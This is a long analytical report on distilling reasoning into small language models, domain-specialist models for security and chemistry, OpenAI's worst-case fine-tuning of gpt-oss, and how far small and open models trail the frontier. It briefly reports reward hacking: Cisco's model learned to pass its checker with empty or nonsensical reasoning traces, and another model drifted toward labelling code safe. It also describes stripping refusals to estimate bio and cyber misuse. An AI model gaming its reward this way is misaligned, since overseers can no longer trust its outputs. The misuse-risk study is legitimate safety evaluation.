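A model with a search engine doesn't have to store everything, but it has to recognize what it is missing and use what it finds. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability to use search results in eight models with up to 14 billion parameters.

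In one experiment, researchers took reasoning traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut them off partway, inserted a short text and let the model continue. The text was either a prompt to reconsider ("Wait, is that correct?"), relevant information that did not give away the answer, or information from an unrelated problem. The test focused on dead ends, points from which the model had not reached the right answer in any of its sampled continuations. At these points, unrelated information had almost no effect, the prompt to reconsider helped a little, and relevant information helped far more.

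Dead ends were considerably more common in science than in mathematics, as expected if missing facts cause many of them, though some may just be wrong turns that the model could not recover from. Small models hit dead ends more often than large ones and also gained less from the information, so looking up the same fact doesn't make a small model perform as well as a large one.

Training can improve this. Lee and colleagues taught a 4B model to send questions to larger models while it worked on a problem. The larger models saw only those questions, not the original problem, and the system rejected questions that copied too much of it. On 1,158 hard problems in mathematics, science, medicine and general reasoning, the share that the small model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%, compared with 41.6% for an unaided 14B model. The trained model also did better than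 versions that retrieved documents.

That is a large gain, though the model solved only 17% of the problems on a single attempt. The help also came from much larger models, which is a more favourable arrangement than giving a small model a web browser. Search can supply only what somebody has written down, and much of the practical experience that laboratory work depends on is not written down.

### When the teacher is too far ahead

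Some student models are too small to learn well from reasoning, even about subjects they know. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of the training set had long traces from a 32B reasoning model, and the other had short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

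| Student | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with the short solutions, while those with 7 billion or more did better with the long traces, by a large margin at 32 billion. The change happened in the same size range for the four Llama students. Teacher size had a similar effect. A 0.5B student scored 20.4 after learning from a 3B teacher but only 16.9 after learning from a 72B one, while a 7B student did better with the larger teacher.

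The 3B student averaged 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, higher than when trained on either kind alone.

Unlike these small models, DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned well from long traces, but DeepSeek used more than 100 times as many examples and started from a model specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that specialised mathematics models had much less trouble with long traces than general models of the same size, and they suspect that limited knowledge of the subject is a main cause. If they are right, traces will help a small model least in fields it knows little about. More data and a better starting point can evidently lower the size at which a model learns well from long traces.

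The same study found that the words the training had made more likely were mostly ones like "wait", "But" and "Let", which mark turns in the reasoning. Small models pick up such words easily. Lee and colleagues compared continuations after a "wait" with continuations in which they had banned such words, and found that small models used them often, but that this improved their answers much less than it did for large models.

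Small students are also less robust. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) tested models on many reworded versions of simple puzzles and later added the R1 students. The small distilled models answered correctly less than 20% of the time. Most distilled models of 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 40 to 60%, as good as R1 or better.

### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked one out for distillation at Apple. Their students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and training used up to 512 billion tokens. Each student started from scratch and learned to match the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary web text. In simplified form, the law is

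student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Both losses measure error in predicting real text. N is the student's size and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens. The factor g stands for the terms that depend on the teacher, and it grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

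Replacing a teacher with a better one therefore has two opposite effects. If the teacher's loss falls by 0.20 but the second term rises by 0.25, the student's loss is 0.05 higher than it would have been with the weaker teacher. Busbridge and colleagues observed this "capacity gap" in their experiments. They also found that the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss. Their formula predicted students' losses to within about 1%.

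The law implies that the best teacher for a small student is often not the best model available, and that larger students do best with stronger teachers. A new frontier model therefore doesn't automatically lead to better small ones. The law also predicts that distillation beats ordinary training when computation is limited and a teacher already exists. Ordinary training catches up with enough data and computation, because the student's size limits its performance either way.

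These experiments covered pre-training, not training on reasoning traces, and predicting web text well is different from solving problems. Some of the models in Li and colleagues' study did worst with the strongest teachers, which is consistent with these results, but nobody can use the numbers in the law to predict how good a 7B student of a 2026 reasoning model would be.

### The imitation models of 2023

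Researchers had doubts about copying from stronger models before reasoning models existed. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens.

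Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than the same models before imitation training, and some scores fell. They had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters who didn't know the subject easily missed the errors.

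In the study by Gudibande and colleagues, ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, and the 7B model scored 17 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT. Training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations lowered the 7B model's score to 10, a gap recovered of minus 50%. Training on 6,000 examples written to resemble the test raised it to 22, recovering 36% of the gap. With the same targeted examples, the 13B model recovered 64%. Narrow copying therefore worked in 2023 too, as the researchers acknowledged. They objected to the claim that a small model could match ChatGPT on all tasks.

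Training on reasoning traces improved students' problem solving more than training on chat answers had. A chat answer mostly shows the student what a good answer looks like, while a trace also shows the steps that lead to it. DeepSeek could also discard wrong solutions, whereas the 2023 imitations were trained on whatever ChatGPT had written. The students still partly copy a style, as the increase in "wait" suggests, but this style includes checking their work, which makes right answers more likely.

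Better base models also explain part of the improvement. Gudibande and colleagues argued that improving them was the most promising approach, and DeepSeek's students started from much stronger models than the 2023 imitations did. Training on the traces clearly helped too, since the 32B student scored far higher than the same base model did after reinforcement learning alone. The 2023 view about facts has held up fairly well. Fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

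### Many attempts and a vote

A small model that is often wrong can still be useful if it gets many attempts. Voting over 64 attempts raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's 7B student from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's single-attempt score. The 1.5B student's score rose from 28.9% to 52.7%. R1 gained less, reaching 86.7%, because it had less room to improve.

Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Say a student model solves a problem 40% of the time and gives each of ten wrong answers 6% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer will come up about 26 times and each wrong one about 4 times, so the vote almost always succeeds. If the student is right 20% of the time but makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, the vote will usually pick the mistake. Voting can therefore give worse results than a single attempt on problems where the model tends to repeat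 the same mistake.

Majority voting also can't help much if the model rarely finds the answer. GPT-4o's score on AIME rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 votes. The 64 attempts take 64 times as much computation as one, but someone who runs the model at home needs only more time and electricity.

AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program can count how many attempts give the same one. This doesn't work for laboratory protocols, because no two match word for word and two that look similar may differ in the one step that matters. Something has to judge each attempt instead. Hariri and colleagues note that a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers will accept more of them as the number of attempts grows. They add that a model used as a judge tends to give long answers higher scores, and that picking the highest-scoring attempt out of many increasingly selects answers the judge has overrated.

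Suppose 1% of a student's attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of these along with 5% of the wrong ones. Only about one in six accepted attempts is then right, whether the student makes 64 attempts or 6,400. With a perfect checker, 6,400 attempts would yield about 64 correct solutions and no wrong ones.

Repeated sampling helps most with tasks where success is easy to recognize. Software often qualifies because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In a laboratory, checking an attempt means running the experiment, which takes days and materials, so extra suggestions from a model are worth little to someone who can't judge which are better.

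### Long tasks with tools

Much practical work involves many interdependent steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Small differences in per-step reliability compound over such a task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model at 97%. Models that detect and fix their errors do better, but the experiments with "wait" suggest that small models are worse at this.

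DeepSeek's distilled models had little chance to learn to use tools, because their training set has no category for it and R1 itself had not improved much at it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software, R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. The gain was much larger on AIME, a mathematics exam, where R1 doubled the ordinary model's score.

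*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that the 7B R1 student was more likely to make up tool use than Alibaba's ordinary 7B model. Turning on the reasoning mode in Qwen3 models also made this more likely. Distillation may not fully explain the R1 student's result, because the student started from a specialised mathematics model that may already have been worse with tools.

The 2026 results from Lee and colleagues suggest that small models can learn some of these skills with little training. Their 4B model could not use the query tool properly at first. They fine-tuned it on a small set of examples in which a single query had rescued a failed attempt, then trained it with only 80 steps of reinforcement learning. Wrong answers earned no reward, and right answers earned more when the attempt had cost less. The model learned to split what it needed to ask into several cheap questions. It did about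 as well as if it had always consulted the strongest model, at close to the price of the cheapest.

Each of these tasks was still a single exam-style problem with a known answer, which made the reward possible. Breaking into a network or doing a week of laboratory work takes far more steps. To train a small model for either in the same way, a developer would first need a reliable method of scoring the attempts.

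## Training a small model for one field

DeepSeek trained its student models mainly on mathematics and code. A developer who needs a model for only one field, such as chemistry or software security, can train it further on material from that field. This domain fine-tuning can supply some of the knowledge missing from reasoning traces, and on some tasks it makes a small model perform as well as much larger ones.

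### Texts, worked examples and checked attempts

Continued pre-training trains a model further on predicting the next word, this time using texts from the field. It mostly adds facts and vocabulary. Cisco used it to turn Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into a security model, Foundation-Sec-8B. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, put the amount of security text at 8 billion tokens. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) gives about 5.1 billion, which Cisco collected from the web and filtered for relevance, duplicates and quality. Even for 8 billion tokens, the rule of thumb for training gives only 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 270 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs less than $600, not counting the work of collecting the text.

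Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples teaches the model how to use what it knows. Cisco fine-tuned its next model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, on about two million examples with reasoning traces, which it generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. This stage was therefore distillation from a closed model.

Reinforcement learning can then improve the model beyond what it learned from its examples, provided a program can check the results. Cisco's model wrote five answers to each problem, and a checker marked each one right or wrong. The checker ignored the reasoning trace, and in early runs the model learned to give correct answers after an empty or nonsensical one. In one case the whole trace was the word "No". Yang and colleagues fixed this by penalising traces that were very short or repetitive.

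Cisco's scores give a rough idea of what each stage contributes. In one test, the model reads a description of a known software flaw and has to name the flaw's type in a standard catalogue. Meta's ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 53.1%. Foundation-Sec scores 70.4% in a version that answers directly and 75.3% in the reasoning version, so over three quarters of the gain came without training on reasoning traces. Most of that share probably came from the security texts, though the versions also differ in their fine-tuning examples.

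### A specialist in labelling software flaws

The table compares the reasoning version with general models on five of the ten security tests that Cisco ran. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Cisco's 8B specialist | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a flaw's type | 53.1 | 75.3 | 54.2 | 68.4 | 72.8 |
| The same, with recent flaws | 47.3 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 60.7 | 70.1 |
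| Knowledge of cyber threats | 60.7 | 69.1 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 81.9 |
| Multi-step security questions | 33.5 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 64.3 |
| Broad security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 88.8 |

The specialist beats GPT-5 at naming a flaw's type on the older test and ties with it on the recent flaws. The recent flaws are better evidence because Cisco chose entries the model had not seen in training. GPT-5 is far ahead on everything else in the table.

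The specialist compares less favorably on SecBench, where it scores slightly below the ordinary Llama model of the same size and 11 points below Qwen3 8B, a newer general model with no special training in security. A better starting model can evidently improve scores more than domain fine-tuning when the questions are broad.

Cisco published these results in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5's release, so the comparison was with a fairly recent model. Cisco wrote two of the tests itself, the one with recent flaws and the one with multi-step questions.

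### A specialist in finding flaws in code

In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model for the harder job of deciding whether code contains a security flaw, and of what type. They started from a general Qwen model and used two open teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's 32B reasoning model QwQ. Each teacher made eight attempts at every piece of code, and the researchers kept the shortest trace that reached the right verdict.

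Often all of the teachers' attempts failed. The researchers then wrote general advice on how to recognise that type of flaw and asked the teachers again with the advice included. They removed the advice from the resulting training examples, so the student learned to solve these cases without it. This yielded about 30% more usable examples and may be one reason the student became more accurate than both of its teachers.

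The student also beat OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the researchers' test set. Those models were eight to ten months old when the paper appeared in December 2025, and both companies had since released stronger ones. Nie and colleagues describe the student as at least 30 times smaller than either model, but neither company publishes its models' sizes.

To see whether the reasoning mattered, the researchers trained another version on the verdicts alone. They measured both with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's warnings that are right with the share of flaws that it catches (1 is perfect). On the Python test, the verdict-only version did better overall, with 0.80 against 0.72. But it scored only 0.50 on types of flaw missing from the training data, while the reasoning version stayed at 0.72. In Java, which neither version had trained on, the verdict-only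 version scored 0.73 and the reasoning version 0.87. The Python test has only 142 samples, but the results on C code show the same pattern. Training on verdicts alone taught the model to recognise familiar flaws, but what it learned from the reasoning traces carried over better to new ones.

It is less clear whether copied reasoning carries over to unfamiliar problems as well as reasoning learned by trial and error. In medicine, *Med-R³* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning came within about 1% and 5% of two reinforcement learning methods on familiar kinds of question, but trailed them by 9% and 10% on an unfamiliar test. When Nie and colleagues added reinforcement learning to their own model, it got worse and began to call far too much code safe. They suspect the scoring was the cause, because reporting a flaw earned full marks only if the model named the exact type, and "safe" was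 an easier answer.

The researchers also tested the model on five real software projects, which contained 25 known flaws in 8,826 functions (self-contained pieces of a program). They built scaffolding that fetched related code on request. They taught the model to use it by training on examples from o3, because o3 was better with tools than the two open teachers. The small model caught nearly as many flaws as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same scaffolding, and it raised fewer false alarms. In one project with two known flaws, Claude flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions.

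The small model fell behind mainly on the web server Nginx, where some flaws depended on distant parts of the program. The commercial models found some of these without seeing the relevant code, perhaps because they had memorised how Nginx works. The small model found 15 previously unreported flaws in the current versions of five popular projects.

### A chemistry specialist

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a 24B chemistry model called ether0 without any continued pre-training. The model learned almost entirely from 640,730 problems with checkable answers, such as predicting the product of a reaction or proposing a molecule with a given formula (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*).

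The researchers first trained the model on about 14,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Because DeepSeek-R1 had a success rate below 1% on many of the chemistry tasks, they kept traces with wrong answers too. The traces showed the model what working through a chemistry problem looks like, but it had to learn to solve the problems through reinforcement learning.

The researchers first trained seven separate models, each on a group of related tasks, then used 186,010 of those models' answers to teach a single model all the tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks took 384 GPUs four days, which would cost roughly $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. At times, up to 90% of the problems in a batch were useless because all the model's attempts got the same score. The researchers reduced this waste by reusing problems on which the model had recently got mixed results.

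The finished model beat all the general models in the comparison, including o1 and a Claude model, on every type of open-answer task. It also beat four human contractors, who had a drawing program but could not look anything up. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. The version of o1 tested was from December 2024, six months before the paper, and OpenAI had since released o3. Narayanan and colleagues found that o3 failed at least one problem that ether0 solved, but a single example is weak evidence.

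### Why narrow models win, and what they lose

Most of a large general model's capacity goes to things that a chemist or a security analyst never asks about. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the estimate cited earlier, an 8B model has room for 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts, which is a good deal for one field but very little for the whole web. Training on the specific task also matters. GPT-5 clearly has more security knowledge than Cisco's model, but Cisco's model had been trained to assign catalogue labels.

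The extra training changes parameters that the model's other abilities also depend on, and a narrow set of examples doesn't repair the damage. Ether0 lost its starting model's ability to hold a conversation and follow general instructions. Cisco's model lost much less, probably because only a little over a quarter of its fine-tuning examples were about security and the rest covered mathematics, code, chat and other subjects. It scored 43.3% on competition mathematics, compared with 47.9% for the ordinary Llama, but 31.7% on GPQA, compared with the ordinary Llama's 25.7%.

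More general training does not always help with the specialist task. Nie and colleagues added 17,000 reasoning examples from mathematics, science and programming, and their model got no better at finding flaws.

These specialist models all give short answers that can be checked with an answer key or a program. The most thorough published attempt to train an open model for more open-ended work, such as planning an attack or troubleshooting an experiment, came from a company that wanted to know how much harm releasing its own model could cause.

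### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the 120B model before release to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. The company used that model because it was the stronger of the two, so the study gives no direct result for a model that fits on a home computer.

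The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computation, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the company's best reinforcement learning methods. They first made a version of the model that almost never refused and had lost no general ability, then trained a separate model for each field. They trained the biology model to search the web while reasoning, and the cyber model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

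The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-answer questions, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite being trained specifically for this. The researchers attributed most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its access to a web browser. Sampling several answers and choosing one by vote did not help.

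The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The version of o3 tested did not refuse requests, so the comparison measured ability. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI, and the two models scored about the same. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its level for serious added risk, but had treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology a month before the gpt-oss release. On OpenAI's scale, therefore, a model could be only slightly more capable than o3 without reaching "High".

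In cyber security, the training raised scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. The researchers also set up five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

Removing refusals could not raise the cyber scores, because the released model had never refused these tasks. Browsing did not help either, because the model did not use the browser in 74% of its attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on good approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

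OpenAI also tried distillation here. It fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, but the scores did not improve. DeepSeek's distilled models had gained a great deal from such training, but unlike gpt-oss, they had not already been through large-scale reinforcement learning. Extra attempts would help gpt-oss only slowly, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching through published code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

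OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

### Other open models

The decision also depended on what people could already download. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese companies: an updated version of R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned biology model was generally the best of the group, but often only slightly. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, slightly ahead of R1 on protocol mistakes, and indistinguishable from all three on the long-answer questions. It clearly led on a new troubleshooting test that OpenAI wrote with PhD biologists. On SecureBio's tests it was 3 to 5 points ahead of R1 with a browser. When gpt-oss had no fine-tuning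 or browser, at least one of the other open models matched or nearly matched it on most tests.

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. That strengthens the case that releasing it added little risk. But it also means nobody had measured the worst case for the models already in circulation, which may have been more capable than their scores suggest.

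### What the test can say about outsiders

The study is good evidence that a less skilled group using similar methods in 2025 would probably not have done better, because OpenAI could barely improve the cyber scores with its own methods.

The results from Wallace and colleagues do not set an upper limit on what anyone could do. They acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and they relied on reinforcement learning rather than further pre-training. They note that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, so further pre-training might have raised the scores. Cisco's results make this plausible, at least for security, since most of the gain in labelling flaws came before the reasoning training.

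A company that hopes to release a model also has little incentive to keep trying to raise its scores. Outside review is one answer. OpenAI gave its methods and results to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which made 17 recommendations. But OpenAI limited the scope of these recommendations, which METR calls intentionally narrow. They had to propose additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous capabilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That is too short for a months-long trial with novices in a laboratory, which would measure uplift far more directly than a question set.

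The test also measured only what was possible in August 2025. Someone who downloads gpt-oss today can use stronger teacher models and better scaffolding than OpenAI had then.

Wallace and colleagues themselves raise another problem with comparing each release to the best existing open model. Suppose every new open model scores three points higher than the last. None of them adds much risk by this standard, yet after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. They therefore argue that developers should also consider a model's absolute level of risk, and they warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach "High".

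## How far small and open models trail the frontier

How soon a small open model could reach a level like "High" depends on how closely such models follow the best closed ones. The usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a score and a given class of models matching it. Discussions of open models often mix up two lags:

- The open lag compares the best open-weight models of any size with the best closed models.
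- The consumer lag compares the best models that fit on one consumer graphics card with the best models of any kind.

The leading open models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. How far the best open models trail the frontier therefore matters for a group that can rent a cluster of servers. For someone with a gaming computer, the relevant lag is that of models small enough to run on it.

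### From dated scores to a lag

Epoch AI published its estimate of the consumer lag in August 2025, with a table of dated scores. In that table, DeepSeek's 32B student, released on 22 January 2025, scores 62% on GPQA Diamond. The first closed model to reach 62% was OpenAI's o1-mini, at its high reasoning setting, on 12 September 2024. The lag at this score is 132 days, or 4.3 months.

The lag can vary greatly depending on the score chosen. OpenAI's o1 reached 75% in December 2024, and no small model in the table had matched that score by August 2025, eight months later. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B came closest, with 74% in July.

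The measured lag also depends on who ran the test. The table lists DeepSeek's 14B student at 48%, which puts it 254 days behind GPT-4o, but DeepSeek reported 59.1%, which puts it 132 days behind o1-mini. Epoch AI uses independent scores where it can because developers' own scores tend to be slightly higher.

Epoch AI estimates the average lag by fitting one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then measuring how far apart in time the two lines are.

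| Test | Average consumer lag |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of many tests) | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

This is the basis for the estimate of 6 to 12 months. The figures overlap somewhat because the index includes both exams above it.

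The lag is longest on LM Arena, and for some models it is much longer than on exams. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond three months after a closed model first passed that level. Yet its Arena rating of 1258 was below that of a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 18 months older and scored 31% on GPQA Diamond. Arena votes are also an imperfect measure of ability, because they partly reflect style, but Phi-4 was evidently less useful to people than its exam score suggested.

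The estimate also depends on how large a model fits on a graphics card. Epoch AI set its limit of 40 billion parameters by assuming compressed weights and 8,000 tokens of text. The card must store a record of that text while the model runs, which takes about 7 gigabytes. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which increases the record to about 16 gigabytes. A 32-gigabyte card then has room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters, although engineers can shrink the record.

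### The small models of 2026

Newer small models have mostly been tested on different benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because the top models had nearly reached the maximum score. But a few 2026 scores allow a rough check on whether the consumer lag has changed.

Google's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, has an Arena rating of 1451, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that its Artificial Analysis index score was comparable to that of GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. Epoch AI published a 2026 table of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score mentioned earlier, with its latest estimate of how far open models trail the frontier. The table includes Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a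 hosted 35B model.

| Small model | Test | Score | Earlier closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | LM Arena | 1451 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1458 (March 2025) | 12 months |
| Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 39 | GPT-5, low setting (August 2025) | 8 months |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash 35B (February 2026) | ECI | 144.9 | o3, 147.3 (April 2025) | 10 months |

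These lags are consistent with the August 2025 estimate. The lags are rough because other closed models may have reached the same scores sooner, and Arena ratings shift as new models are added.

A more recent model, Qwen 3.8 27B, seems to have done better. It scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, just one point behind two much larger open models, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion), as Willison (2026) pointed out in August. But Mozilla's report, with data up to 1 September, puts the best open model that runs on a single GPU at 40 on the index, 23 points below the top score, according to Tom's Hardware. The two figures conflict, perhaps because Mozilla's chart did not yet include the new Qwen model.

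Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, because its tests change. The machine-learning engineer Sebastian Raschka avoids this problem by tracking models on one fixed version of another score, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B highest among small models, and Artificial Analysis scores them at 306 and 303 on the same index. The best small model therefore trailed the best open model by about 30 points, roughly the same as the gap between the best open and closed models.

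All these tests measure skill and knowledge together. Li found almost no improvement in knowledge of obscure facts over nearly three years among models of the same size, so small models have barely been catching up on such facts. A lag of 6 to 12 months is therefore a poor guide to tasks that depend on details people rarely write down.

### Open models of any size

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Four months is well within the earlier interval, and the two analyses used somewhat different methods, so the increase is not good evidence that the gap is widening.

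For each day in the period, the newer analysis takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026. GPT-5.1 had scored 149.7 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 had scored 153.7 in December, so on these scores alone Kimi K2.6 was four or five months behind.

The rule for "not significantly better" favors open models. Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these samples, it counts as having caught up, even though it is probably still weaker. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher raises the average lag from four months to six.

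Other estimates are similar. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to calculate a gap of 4.4 months, although its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy for open models. Raschka finds that most leading open models were two to six months behind when they were released. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that AISI's research suggests leading Chinese open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

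Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide recent AI history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They conclude that this time has halved with each era. An updated version of R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, while Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents.

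This trend rests on only three eras, and it depends on which model starts each one. If the agent era had started with GPT-5.2, the last figure would have been six months. Even if open models catch up to a particular older model faster, the current lag may not be smaller, because closed models keep improving in the meantime. Håvard Ihle, who runs the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, finds in *How far behind are open models?* (2026) that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

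### Public tests and private tests

Developers can train on the questions in a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident. Cloutier and colleagues note that even without the questions, developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their lag in real use may be somewhat longer than their lag on benchmarks.

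Ihle compared how far open models lag closed ones on nine public benchmarks and on eight private ones, whose questions cannot be downloaded. For most tests, he set thresholds at every 5%. He measured the lag as the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each of those thresholds was about 4.3 months.

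Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the first model to pass a threshold could have been missing from the data. Claude Opus 4.7 selected which comparisons to keep, with some corrections by hand, leaving about 110. By late May 2026, open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public tests understated the lag by almost a factor of two.

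The figure from private tests may be too high, however. People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own servers. Instead, they use other companies that host the open model and promise not to keep the data. These companies sometimes run the model with subtle faults that lower its scores, and Ihle acknowledges that this would inflate the lag on private tests in particular.

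Some private tests may also favour closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the mathematics benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Testing a closed model on ARC-AGI sends the puzzles through the company's own servers. Developers reported many of the scores on public tests themselves, which could make the lag on those tests look too small.

The public and private tests also measure different things. All the tests that Ihle classes as reasoning are private, so open models may do worse on them because the tasks are unfamiliar or harder in some other way, not only because the questions are private. A cleaner comparison would use public and private questions from the same test.

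The general pattern still seems real. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, also notes that open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, although it considers it naive to attribute Chinese models' success to benchmark tuning alone. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they chose. They attribute this preference partly to the software around Claude.

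Nobody has published the same public-against-private comparison for models that fit on a consumer graphics card. If their lag grew by a similar factor, it would rise from 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond to more than a year. It could grow by more, given Epoch AI's warning about small models.

### How much of this is distillation

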